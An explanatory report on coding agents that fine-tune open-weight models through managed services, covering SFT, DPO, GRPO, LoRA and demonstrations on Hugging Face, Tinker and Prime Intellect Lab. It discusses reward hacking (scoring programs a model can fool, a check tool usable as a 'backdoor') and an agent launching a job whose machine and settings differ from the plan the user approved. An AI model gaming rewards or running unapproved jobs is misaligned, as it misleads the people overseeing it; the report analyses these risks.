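# Coding agents that fine-tune AI models through managed training services

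## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the services that run them

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further, usually on much less data than it was first trained on, to give it a new skill or style. For large language models this requires expensive chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and until recently it also required engineers who could keep many GPUs working together. Several companies now rent out GPUs along with the software that runs them. Since December 2025, people have also begun handing much of the remaining work to coding agents, which are language models that can write files and run commands, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A person types a request in English, and the agent prepares the data and launches the training that produces the new model. People disagree about how much of the work the agent does, and this is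 hard to judge without knowing what the work involves.

### Base models and training on examples

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, put leading models at upwards of a trillion parameters and tens of trillions of tokens.

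The result is a base model. It continues text fluently, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions like it, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it further on smaller and narrower data, and many release both the base model and an official instruct model that follows instructions. If the developer publishes the weights, the models are called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can train either version further. All the training described below starts from open-weight models.

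Most projects start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), according to Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from the company that hosts a large public library of open models and datasets. Someone collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those answers. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the cross-entropy:

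loss = −Σ wₜ · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and wₜ is normally 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens, so the model learns to write only the answers. An answer token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. A program called the optimizer then moves all the parameters a small step in that direction. The size of the step depends on the learning rate. The learning rate, the number of examples per batch and the number of passes through the data are hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before the run starts.

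SFT can only imitate, so it needs answers worth imitating. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by with comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one that a person or another program preferred ("chosen") and one that lost ("rejected"). The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before the run, β a constant, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy did. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict human preferences and then optimized against its scores; DPO skips that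 model. Developers typically run it after a round of SFT.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

SFT and DPO usually train a model on a fixed file of answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new answers during training, and a scoring rule determines which ones to reinforce. Where a computer can check the result, the rule can be a short program, such as one that compares the final number with the known solution to a maths problem or runs the tests for a coding task. No one has to write example answers, but the model learns whatever the program rewards, including any trick that fools the program.

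Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn such scores into training, and it is the default in the hosted RL service of the company Prime Intellect. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage that depends on how it did against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5, so the variance is 1.5/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Some programs divide the 1.5 by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. Training makes the tokens of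 the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows where the method gets its signal:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
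| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When few answers in a group succeed, training reinforces them strongly. When every answer succeeds or every answer fails, the model learns nothing from the group, because no answer's reward differs from the mean. If the model solves each question 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, and the run uses most of its GPU time on groups that don't change the model. The share of useful groups is 57% at a 10% success rate and 83% at an 80% success rate. Prime Intellect therefore advises customers to test the untrained model first and look for an average reward of roughly 10% to 80%. A model that always fails needs easier questions or a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first.

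The program that writes answers and the program that updates the weights usually run separately, so the model may have changed by the time an answer reaches the trainer. The policy-gradient loss in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced it.

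*OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026), an open-source training system from the University of Illinois, uses the same data format for SFT and RL, a string of tokens with a mask that marks the ones the model should learn from. The marked tokens carry weights in SFT, and advantages and the old probabilities in RL. If the model used a tool, the tool's output stays in the string as context, but the mask leaves it out of the loss because the model did not write it.

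### LoRA

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With a common optimizer and number format, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. An Nvidia A100, a standard data-centre GPU, has up to 80 gigabytes. Developers can either split the model over several GPUs or train fewer parameters.

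Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes the second course. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A has r rows and one column for each of the layer's inputs, while B has one row for each output and r columns. The user picks the rank r, which is a small number, and the constant α sets how strongly the addition counts. Only A and B change during training. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 parameters each, so the run trains 131,072 parameters, or one for every 128 in the full matrix. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory, but at two bytes each they take only 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The gradients and optimizer records shrink along with the number of trained parameters.

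The trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that users can store, send or swap separately from the base model. Schulman argued that LoRA suits fine-tuning because the data is so small relative to the model that updating every weight seems wasteful. The case is strongest for RL, where a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so the scores from 10,000 attempts hold little more than a kilobyte of information. Thinking Machines, the AI company where Schulman did this work, believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially in RL. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a training service that offers only LoRA. Prime Intellect started a closed trial of full fine-tuning. According to its *Full Fine-Tuning (Beta)*, training changes every parameter and each run gets its own cluster.

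### Coding agents and skills

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, the scaffold, that lets it act on a computer. The scaffold sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that may include a command; the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model stops issuing commands or reaches a limit. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode are all scaffolds, and nothing in the loop is specific to machine learning. The agent fine-tunes a model the same way it would repair a website, by editing a script, running a command, reading the error message and editing the script again. The training runs on remote GPUs and changes the weights of a separate open-weight model, not those of the agent's own model.

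A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that a coding agent loads when it meets a particular kind of task. It adds text to what the agent's model reads, without retraining the model. Hugging Face's training skill covers which GPU suits each size of model, how to log in to the service and when to prefer LoRA, and it includes a training script for the agent to adapt. Some of its instructions are fixed rules, such as using LoRA for any model above 3 billion parameters, or checking before a DPO run that the dataset has columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected". The same skill works in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Other companies package their knowledge in similar ways. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) mentions skills and special documentation for coding agents in its library of training recipes, and Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) describes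 a single command that prepares a workspace for the customer's agent. An agent that picks a sensible GPU may therefore be following an engineer's written instructions rather than working out the choice itself.

### Three kinds of training service

Managed training services differ mainly in whether the customer supplies a complete program, a training loop, or a configuration file and a task.

Hugging Face Jobs runs a complete program that the customer supplies. The customer specifies a command, a Docker image (a package with the software that the command needs) and a type of machine. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* lists GPU machines from $0.40 an hour, for the smaller of two machines with a single Nvidia T4, to $40 an hour, for one with eight H200s. Machines without a GPU start at $0.01 an hour. Hugging Face charges by the minute, and only while the job is starting or running. In an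 example from Hugging Face, one function call submits a fine-tuning script, sft.py, and specifies the base model, the software library the script needs and the GPU to use. The service then finds a free machine, loads the software and starts the script. If the job begins to fail, the service suspends it and stops charging.

That is about all a job runner does, because it runs every script the same way, whatever the script is for. The script itself must load the model, split it across the GPUs if there are several, and copy the finished weights off the machine, because the machine's disk is temporary. By default, a job stops after 30 minutes, so a one-hour training run is cut off halfway through unless the customer asks for more time.

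RL on a job runner takes even more setup, because the machines that generate answers need new weights after each update. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system that Dirhoussi and his colleagues at Hugging Face built. The trainer ran as one Job, and several copies of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, ran as separate Jobs on other machines. A rank-1 LoRA adapter takes up only a few megabytes, so the trainer could pass each new version through a storage folder shared by all the Jobs. A small relay program in front of the vLLM copies signaled them all to load it, and sent each request to the copy that already had the start of that text in memory. On a job runner, either the customer or the author of a library the customer uses has to do this work.

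Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, divides the work at a different place. The customer writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The loop holds the data, the scoring rule and the loss, and it reaches the GPUs through a handful of functions, of which Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists four:

- forward_backward takes a batch of data and a loss, and computes the gradients.
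- optim_step uses those gradients to update the weights.
- sample generates text from the model.
- save_state stores the state of the training run.

SFT repeats the first two calls, forward_backward and optim_step. In a GRPO step, the customer's program first calls sample to get eight answers to each question, scores them with its own code and computes the advantages. It then sends the answers through forward_backward with a policy-gradient loss, calls optim_step, and samples the next answers from the updated weights. The customer can also run DPO by writing a loss over pairs of answers, though a custom loss requires an extra pass through the model. Together AI sells a similar service, and its *Together Post-Training* describes the same division of work, in which the customer writes the training loop and the company runs the machines.

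Thinking Machines handles scheduling, machine allocation and failure recovery, and splits large models over many GPUs. A customer can move from a small model to one with a trillion parameters by changing one string in the code. To keep the GPUs busy, Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains, a pool of machines repeats the same operations in lockstep and may advance several customers' adapters in each cycle. Customers can share the machines because each of them trains only a small LoRA adapter.

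Some details of how the service works still affect the customer's code. A training loop that waits for the result of forward_backward before sending optim_step uses three cycles per training step, while a loop that sends both together uses one. Adding a time limit to each request, a normal precaution elsewhere, can halt a run when the service is busy, because every request expires and the program sends it again, which increases the load. A coding agent that relied on general programming habits could make both mistakes, and the recipes and documentation exist partly to prevent them.

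Tinker's internal design is not public, but Zhu and You's open system gives an idea of how to keep weights synchronized. Its training workers update the adapter, while the workers that generate answers read only from frozen snapshots of it and load a new snapshot at set points, so every answer comes from a known version of the model. Otherwise, the old probabilities in the RL loss might come from a half-updated model, and the correction would be wrong without anyone noticing.

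Prime Intellect's platform, Lab, takes over the training loop as well. The customer supplies an RL environment and a short configuration file, but writes no GRPO code. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* divides the environment into a set of tasks, a harness (the program and tools through which the model attempts them) and measures of reward. The example in Prime Intellect's *Getting Started* trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters to reverse text. Its configuration file sets 100 steps, a batch of 64 answers with eight to each question, a learning rate of 0.000003, and two GPUs, one for training and one for generating answers. Each step thus covers eight questions, and the whole run uses 6,400 answers.

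Prime Intellect runs three programs for a reinforcement learning job. An inference server holds the current model and generates the answers. A trainer, which can spread the model over many GPUs, updates the weights. An orchestrator runs the model on the tasks, computes the advantages, packs the answers into batches for the trainer and passes new weights from the trainer to the server. The three programs do not wait for one another, so some answers come from slightly outdated weights. A setting in the configuration file limits how old an answer may be before the system discards it. The service rejects a faulty configuration before it reserves a GPU or charges anything.

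When Lab launched in February 2026, many customers shared the same GPUs through LoRA, and they later paid by the token, much as on Tinker. Prime Intellect scheduled that shared service to stop accepting new runs on October 8, 2026, and customers now rent their own GPUs by the hour. The current service saves a model's weights only if the customer sets up a storage volume and adds the right lines to the configuration file. Otherwise, the run ends with a set of graphs and no model. Saved weights must also be converted before other programs can load them. As of late 2026, the converter needs a settings file that hosted runs do not save, so customers have to get it from Prime Intellect's support staff.

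### Ten decisions in a fine-tuning project

A fine-tuning project involves about ten decisions on any service. The person who wants the model, the company behind the service, the author of a skill or the coding agent can make each one. Some decisions concern strategy, which covers the training method, the data source and the order of training stages. Others concern execution, which is carrying out the chosen plan by formatting the data, setting hyperparameters, running jobs and fixing errors.

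1. Goal and measure of success. Someone decides what the new model should do better and which score would prove it. A person nearly always supplies the goal, but if the request is as loose as "make it good at maths", the agent has to pick the test.

2. Base model. A larger model costs more and often starts out better at the task. Each service has its own list of models, which narrows the choice before anyone makes it.

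3. Data or RL environment. The project needs examples, preference pairs, or tasks with a scoring program, and someone has to find them, write them or generate them with another model. Hugging Face calls the format of the dataset the most common cause of failed training. An agent can check the format on a cheap machine beforehand, but the check will not reveal whether the examples are any good.

4. Method. The options include SFT, DPO and RL, alone or in sequence, and LoRA or full fine-tuning. On Tinker the company has already settled the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

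5. Hyperparameters. These include the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, the LoRA rank and, for GRPO, the size of the group. Recipes and skills come with defaults, so a run can have sensible values without anyone on the project having thought about them.

6. Hardware and launch. A customer of Hugging Face Jobs picks the machine, and a customer of Lab says how many GPUs go to training and how many to writing answers. On Tinker the customer never chooses a GPU.

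7. Monitoring and repair. Someone has to watch the loss or the reward, notice when a run has crashed or stopped improving, and find the cause. A service can replace a broken machine. A learning rate that is too high, or a scoring program that the model has learned to fool, is for the person or the agent to catch.

8. Evaluation. The new model and the old one should face the same test under the same conditions. The test is worth little if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a fault known as contamination.

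9. Next experiment. After a disappointing result someone chooses between adjusting a hyperparameter, replacing the data, switching to another method and giving up. A skill can offer advice here, but the choice rests on what this particular run showed.

10. Spending and release. Someone sets the budget and decides when a run is no longer worth its cost. Someone also decides whether the finished weights stay private or go onto a public site, where anyone can download them. An agent that holds a payment account and a login with permission to publish can do both without asking, unless a person has told it to stop and check.

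## The case that agents can run the whole job: Claude Code and Codex on Hugging Face

In December 2025, Hugging Face published two tutorials, one for Claude Code and one for Codex, and concluded in both that a coding agent can "handle the full lifecycle of model fine-tuning". Hugging Face listed the steps as validating data, selecting hardware, generating scripts, submitting jobs, monitoring progress and converting the finished model to other file formats. The company argued that people used to need specialist skills for this work and can now do it through conversation.

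The list covers only execution. It leaves out choosing the data, testing the new model and deciding what to try next, and validating data here means checking its format. The claim as Hugging Face worded it could be true even if a person made most of the choices that matter.

### One sentence to Claude Code

The December 4 tutorial requires a Hugging Face account. The user gives the agent a login token with write access to the account and installs the training skill, then asks Claude Code in one sentence to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on the dataset open-r1/codeforces-cots "for instruction following". Qwen3-0.6B is a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already trained it to follow instructions. The dataset contains programming-contest problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

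Claude Code first checks the dataset to see which training methods its columns suit. It can do this on a machine without a GPU for a fraction of a cent. It then chooses SFT, adapts a training script from the skill and picks the t4-small, which is the cheapest GPU machine on offer and is big enough for a model of this size.

Before it launches anything, Claude Code shows the user a summary with the model, the dataset, the method and the machine. It estimates 20 minutes at about $0.75 an hour, for a total of about $0.30. It also gives the finished model's name on the Hub, Hugging Face's public library, and asks, "Should I submit?" The user can change any of this or ask for a trial on 100 examples first.

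If the user agrees, Claude Code submits the job and replies with a job number and a link to a live chart of the loss. The user can then close the terminal. When the user later asks for an update, Claude Code reads the logs and summarizes them. When training ends, the script uploads the model to the Hub.

Twenty minutes at $0.75 an hour comes to $0.25, so the estimate has a small margin. At the $0.40 an hour that Hugging Face (2026) quoted for the same machine in February, the run would cost about $0.13. These prices are for a demonstration; the tutorial puts a full run at $1 to $2 for a model below 1 billion parameters and $15 to $40 for one with 3 to 7 billion. The prices also cover only the GPU. A reader asked in the post's comments how many tokens the agent would use, but nobody answered.

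The exchange in the tutorial looks like an illustration rather than a log of a real run. The job number is abc123xyz, and a later status message shows the same job 45 minutes in with about 20 minutes left, although the estimate was 20 minutes in total. Hugging Face gave no test score for the finished model, so readers can't tell whether the thirty-cent training run improved it.

The company was also inconsistent about how large a model the skill could train. Early in the tutorial, it said the skill supported models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it later called the skill unsuitable for models above 7 billion. A reader asked which was right and guessed 7 billion. The Codex tutorial, published a week later, gave a range of 0.5 to 7 billion. The 7 billion limit may have reflected caution more than a technical barrier, because an early version of Hugging Face's skill file already recommended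 machines for models above 13 billion.

### Codex adds a test and a running report

Hugging Face's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models* (December 11, 2025) used a prompt with a more demanding task. Codex had to start an experiment to improve a model's coding through SFT on the same dataset, keep a written report, and evaluate the models on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems with tests that the model's programs have to pass. The tutorial is better evidence than the Claude Code one because it includes real job numbers and timestamps from December 9.

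Codex wrote its planned settings into the report before it submitted the job. A later message, after 10 minutes and 38 seconds of work, announced that the training job was live and that a test of the untrained Qwen3-0.6B was in the queue. By then several settings had changed:

| Setting | Plan in the report | Launched job |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | a10g-small | a10g-large |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
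| Data held out to check the loss | 5% | 2% |
| Length of training | one pass, then three "after first check" | 1,000 steps |
| Saving and checking | every 500 steps | every 200 steps |
| LoRA | not listed | yes |

The batch size stayed at eight examples, so 1,000 steps covered 8,000 examples. Hugging Face didn't explain the changes. LoRA and the a10g-large machine both appear in the skill's sample script, so Codex may have gone back to that template. In February 2026 Hugging Face put the larger machine at about $3 an hour, against $1 for the smaller one.

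The new learning rate is harder to defend. LoRA usually works best with a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but Codex lowered the rate when it added LoRA. Hugging Face's LoRA example from February uses 0.0002, ten times Codex's 0.00002. Codex may have picked a stock value, since another user's script for the same model and dataset, *train_qwen_codeforces.py*, uses the same rate.

The plan also capped each example at 2,048 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer*, a later copy of the skill, the training library cuts off the end of long examples and has a default limit of 1,024 tokens. R1 often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final program, so a cap like this can remove the program and leave only part of the reasoning. The launch message lists no cap, so it's unclear what limit the job used. A format check would pass the dataset whatever the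 limit was.

### A gain of about six problems

Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.306 on HumanEval before the training and 0.342 after it, so the new model solved about six more of the benchmark's 164 problems.

A test of 164 problems is a small sample of all the problems that someone might have set. The usual estimate of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of problems:

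- before training: √(0.306 × 0.694 / 164) = 0.036
- after training: √(0.342 × 0.658 / 164) = 0.037

Each score therefore has a standard error of about 3.6 or 3.7 percentage points, as large as the gain. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 5.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points would not be unusual even if training had no effect.

Both versions of the model were tested on the same problems, however, so comparing them problem by problem could be more precise. Suppose the trained model gained six problems and lost none. If each change were a coin toss, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. If instead it gained 16 problems and lost 10, the net gain would also be six, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Hugging Face published only the totals, which don't show which case is closer to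 what happened.

An earlier table in the same tutorial gives the untrained model a total of 0.304, not 0.306. With one attempt per problem, neither 0.306 nor 0.342 is a possible score; the nearest are 0.305 (50 correct answers) and 0.341 (56). The testing program may have averaged several attempts at each problem, which would make the standard errors somewhat smaller. Readers can't check this because the links to the logs in the final table are unfilled placeholders.

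### Who made the ten decisions

The two tutorials split the ten decisions in a fine-tuning project as follows:

| Decision | Claude Code tutorial | Codex tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure of success | Person set the goal; no measure | Person set both |
| 2. Base model | Person | Unclear |
| 3. Data | Person | Person named the dataset; Codex used a Python subset |
| 4. Method | Claude Code chose SFT | Person chose SFT; Codex added LoRA |
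| 5. Hyperparameters | Claude Code | Codex |
| 6. Hardware and launch | Claude Code proposed; person approved | Codex proposed; person approved |
| 7. Monitoring and repair | Claude Code, on request | Codex, on request |
| 8. Evaluation | None | Codex tested the starting model and left the other test for later |
| 9. Next experiment | None | None |
| 10. Spending and release | Person approved | Person approved |

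The base model in the Codex tutorial is unclear because a name seems to be missing after "on" in the prompt, which asks for better "code solving abilities on using SFT". Either the person named a model and the name was lost in the published text, or Codex picked Qwen3-0.6B, which appears in another of the tutorial's sample prompts.

The choice of data probably mattered most, and the person who chose the data had good reason to expect it to work. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the company built the dataset, which has nearly 100,000 samples, and had already used it to train two strong coding models. The Codex experiment ran under the account of a Hugging Face user, burtenshaw, who had fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Google model on the same data by April 2025. Burtenshaw's *Model Card for burtenshaw/GemmaCoder-3-12B* reports that the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test,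 rose from 21.9% to 32.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.5% to 61.0%. Codex tested only coding, as the prompt had asked, so it would have missed a similar loss in the small model.

Codex did make one useful choice about the data. It trained on a subset with solutions in Python, the language of HumanEval, although the prompt did not mention that subset. Hugging Face's staff had prepared it, and its name marks it as decontaminated, meaning they had tried to remove problems that also appear in tests.

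Evaluation was supposed to be the improvement over the Claude Code tutorial, but Codex did only part of it unprompted. Codex's launch message included a command for testing the trained model, with an instruction for the user to "trigger" it once a checkpoint had reached the Hub. Elsewhere in the Codex tutorial, Hugging Face wrote that its tracking tool, Trackio, would run the evaluations and select the best checkpoint. The final table has a score for the trained model, so either the user or Codex ran the test, but the tutorial doesn't show that exchange.

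Nothing went wrong in either tutorial. Hugging Face described what an agent would suggest after a crash, such as a smaller batch if the GPU ran out of memory, but it didn't show an agent recovering from one. Codex came closest to planning a further experiment when it wrote that it would extend training to three passes after a first check, but the tutorial ends without that extension.

### The approval step

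The agent asks "Should I submit?" before it spends money, so the user can stop it. A user who says yes also approves the model's release, because the script uploads it automatically. Two readers asked under the Claude Code tutorial whether the model would be private or public, and neither got a reply there. The skill's sample scripts turn on the upload but don't use the option that makes the model private.

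Hugging Face did not write this question into the skill. In both the early version and the later copy, which was in circulation in June 2026, Hugging Face instructs the agent to write the training script and submit the job "immediately" whenever a user asks to train a model. Both versions also have the agent offer a cost estimate if a job will take more than an hour or cost more than $5, but the thirty-cent run falls well below both limits.

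The pause in the tutorials must therefore come from the agent's own model, the scaffold's permission settings or the person who wrote the example. Codex has a setting that controls when it asks for approval. Hugging Face turns approval requests off in the command that checks the installation, which is harmless because that command only has Codex summarize its instructions. With the same setting on a training request, Codex could well submit the job, incur the charge and upload the model without asking.

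When Hugging Face described the process again in February 2026, the agent went straight from generating the script to submitting it. Users now have to remember to ask for a cost estimate, which the company advised doing before a large job.

Even if a user approves a plan, the agent may run a different job. The sample approval message in the Codex tutorial proposes a t4-small machine for about $0.30, in the same words as the Claude Code tutorial, but the actual job ran on an a10g-large. We don't know what the user saw before that launch. A user who approved the plan in Codex's report would have agreed to a different machine, learning rate and length of training than Codex used.

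### Tutorials and open-ended prompts

Defenders of Hugging Face's view could fairly reply that these posts are tutorials. A tutorial needs a small, cheap example that readers can repeat, so the writer chooses the model and data in advance. The agent's lack of freedom then comes from the format and is weak evidence about its ability. The posts appeared during Hugging Face's *Humanity's Last Hackathon (of 2025)* (2025), a month of weekly exercises with coding agents, including one on SFT. The Codex tutorial also encourages readers to go further and ask which model or dataset is best for coding.

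The reply is a good reason not to treat the tutorials as a limit on what agents can do. But Hugging Face published no result from an open-ended prompt in either tutorial, and two months later, in February, it told users to be specific about the model and dataset and to give the exact Hub name of each.

The tools have improved a good deal since then. In December 2025, the collection from Hugging Face (2025) had four skills, for creating datasets, evaluating models, training models and publishing papers. By April 2026, Hugging Face's *Skills* listed 13, including separate ones for tracking experiments and training image models. Anthropic added the collection to its plugin directory as *Hugging Face Skills*, which offers the training, dataset and evaluation skills to Claude Code users.

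The training skill now also supports Unsloth, a library that Hugging Face says trains about twice as fast and uses about 60% less GPU memory. In February the company extended its hardware guide to cover models with up to 13 billion parameters, above the limit in the December tutorials. The skill also has a new script that looks up which models lead on a given benchmark, which helps an agent choose a base model when the user hasn't specified one.

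Hugging Face has since rebuilt the command-line program that agents use to reach the Hub and its GPUs, as it explained in *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026). It has also moved toward agents that run a series of experiments. In *ml-intern*, Roucher announced a Hugging Face agent that fixes and creates datasets, runs training jobs and iterates without a person. *context-course*, a Hugging Face course in the catalogue of the software company Tessl, divides the work among planner, reviewer and worker agents, with each worker testing one change to a training script on Hugging Face Jobs.

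## Agents launching runs on Tinker, Prime Intellect Lab and SageMaker

In both Hugging Face tutorials, the user named the dataset, and the only test was OpenAI's HumanEval. In demonstrations on other services, agents found or made their own training data, and several wrote the program that tested whether the new model was better. A mistake in that program can spoil the training or make a failed run look like a success.

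### Inkling and the letter e

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. The company immediately published the full weights and opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, *Inkling* (2026), included a demonstration in which the model fine-tuned itself.

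Inkling ran inside the scaffold OpenCode. A person asked it to use Tinker to train itself never to use the letter e, and then to switch to the new version. The company chose this task because prompting alone does not reliably produce the behaviour.

Inkling began by writing a 70-line file, objective.py, with a description of the goal, an instruction for generating example answers, a threshold of 10, a switch that turns off the teacher model, and a scoring function. The function gives an answer 0 points if it contains "e" or "E" and 10 if it doesn't. Inkling also generated the training examples and the test. With no teacher, it probably wrote the example answers itself while following the instruction to avoid the letter, and the threshold probably removed any answers that still contained it. Training on the rest would teach the model to avoid the letter without being instructed to.

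Tinker then ran 96 steps of supervised fine-tuning, three passes through 32 batches. The whole process took about 27 minutes and ended with the word PASS and a note that the objective had improved. Inkling loaded a skill for updating its own weights and ran a script that queued the new checkpoint. Inkling's weights did not change until a separate supervisor program restarted the session with that checkpoint.

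Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling "wrote its own fine-tuning job, ran it, and evaluated the result". This is true of the data and the test, but the log shows that the training loop came from the company's public library of Tinker recipes. The capitalized names in objective.py also look like blanks in a template, and the closing message mentions a "pipeline" that Inkling never writes in the demonstration. Inkling most likely filled in the goal, the data instruction and the scoring rule, and existing code did the rest.

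The scoring rule is also very easy to satisfy. Inkling's own instruction asked for long, natural, grammatical answers, but the function checks only for the letter. An empty answer or a row of random consonants scores 10. The company printed one answer from the new model, to a question about what to do when your team releases a large language model. It advises that "you should party, thank staff, post a summary, watch for bugs", and goes 26 words without an e. That answer is decent, but the company did not publish the number of test questions or the share of answers without an e before and after training. The person had asked for a model that never uses the letter, and "improved" is a much weaker result.

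The new model also went back into OpenCode, where it is supposed to work as a coding agent. A model that fully obeyed the request to avoid the letter e could hardly write a program, because Python words such as "def", "return" and "else" contain it. The demonstration stops after one chat answer, so it is unclear how much of its coding ability Inkling kept.

### Scoring a meeting

Most useful jobs are harder to score than a ban on one letter, which a few lines of code can check. In Prime Intellect's guide *Your First Model Training*, an agent tries to train a model for one such job, scheduling meetings. The guide is for people with no experience of reinforcement learning or even programming. The agent is OpenCode running OpenAI's Codex 5.3. It starts in a workspace that Prime Intellect's setup command has already filled with a software library, instructions and sample configurations.

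The person's prompt runs to roughly 500 words and makes many of the design decisions. Each task has a group of people with busy calendars. Some constraints are hard, such as a required attendee's existing appointment, and breaking one gives a score of 0. Others are soft, such as a preference for mornings, and lower a person's satisfaction, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the meeting time is valid, then

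score = Σ (weight of attendee × satisfaction of attendee)

with weights that add up to 1. The person also listed the tools the model should have, which let it look at calendars and constraints, check the score of a proposed time and submit a final choice.

The agent had to turn this into a program that generates tasks, proves that each has a solution and calculates the best possible score. It also had to decide how much each broken preference lowers the score. A bad example in SFT teaches the model one bad answer, and someone can find it by reading the data. But in RL the scoring program is applied to every answer the model writes, and thousands of attempts will eventually hit any flaw in it. The prompt therefore included instructions to discourage "backdoor" strategies and to make random guessing score poorly.

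In one of the generated tasks, seven people need a 90-minute meeting within five days. There are 18 possible starting times a day, and eight of the 90 total are valid. The best time scores 0.797, and the random baseline is 0.063. If that baseline is the average over all 90 times and invalid times score zero, the eight valid ones average 0.063 × 90/8 = 0.71. A valid time then gets, on average, about 89% of the best possible score, so on this task the model gets most of its reward for avoiding clashes and little for matching people's preferences.

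The tool that checks a proposed time is the obvious backdoor. With unlimited checks, a model could try all 90 times and submit the best one without reading a single calendar. The agent limited it to six checks. A model that spent all six on random times would still find a valid one about 44% of the time:

1 − (82/90 × 81/89 × 80/88 × 79/87 × 78/86 × 77/85) = 0.44

Since an average valid time scores 0.71, blind checking earns at least 0.31, about five times the random baseline. A model that reads the calendars can do much better, so training should still favor reading them. But with a limit of 20 checks, blind guessing would have been a good strategy, and the program would not have crashed.

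Other choices in the scoring are matters of opinion. The best time in this task clashes with the calendar of Reese, an optional attendee who has the largest weight of the seven, 0.189. The program can apply whatever rule the agent wrote, but only someone who knows the group can judge whether meeting without Reese is sensible. The person had also asked for a viewer that draws the calendars in the terminal, which lets someone who can't read the code notice such cases.

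### From the environment to a training run

A second, much shorter prompt told the agent to try the environment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The person wrote that if these models could not score above zero, there must be a bug or the instructions were unclear. This is a good way to detect impossible tasks but a poor way to detect backdoors, because a model that found one would also score above zero. It is also a poor guide to how often Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model the person wanted to train, would succeed at the start, which matters because GRPO needs a mixture of good and bad attempts to learn from.

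The person chose the model, a batch of 128 attempts and eight attempts per task. The guide's configuration also sets 100 steps, medium difficulty, 512 training tasks and a maximum of 18 turns per attempt. Each step covers 16 tasks, and the full run uses 12,800 attempts, so each training task comes up about three times. The agent was told to launch the run "Once you feel good about the env", so the agent decided when the scoring program was ready and when to start spending money.

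Prime Intellect called the environment fully functional and published the run with its training curves. The guide is good evidence that an agent can build an environment and start a run from two prompts. It does not give a score for Qwen before or after training, so it is weak evidence of how well the resulting model schedules meetings.

### Old instructions and missing models

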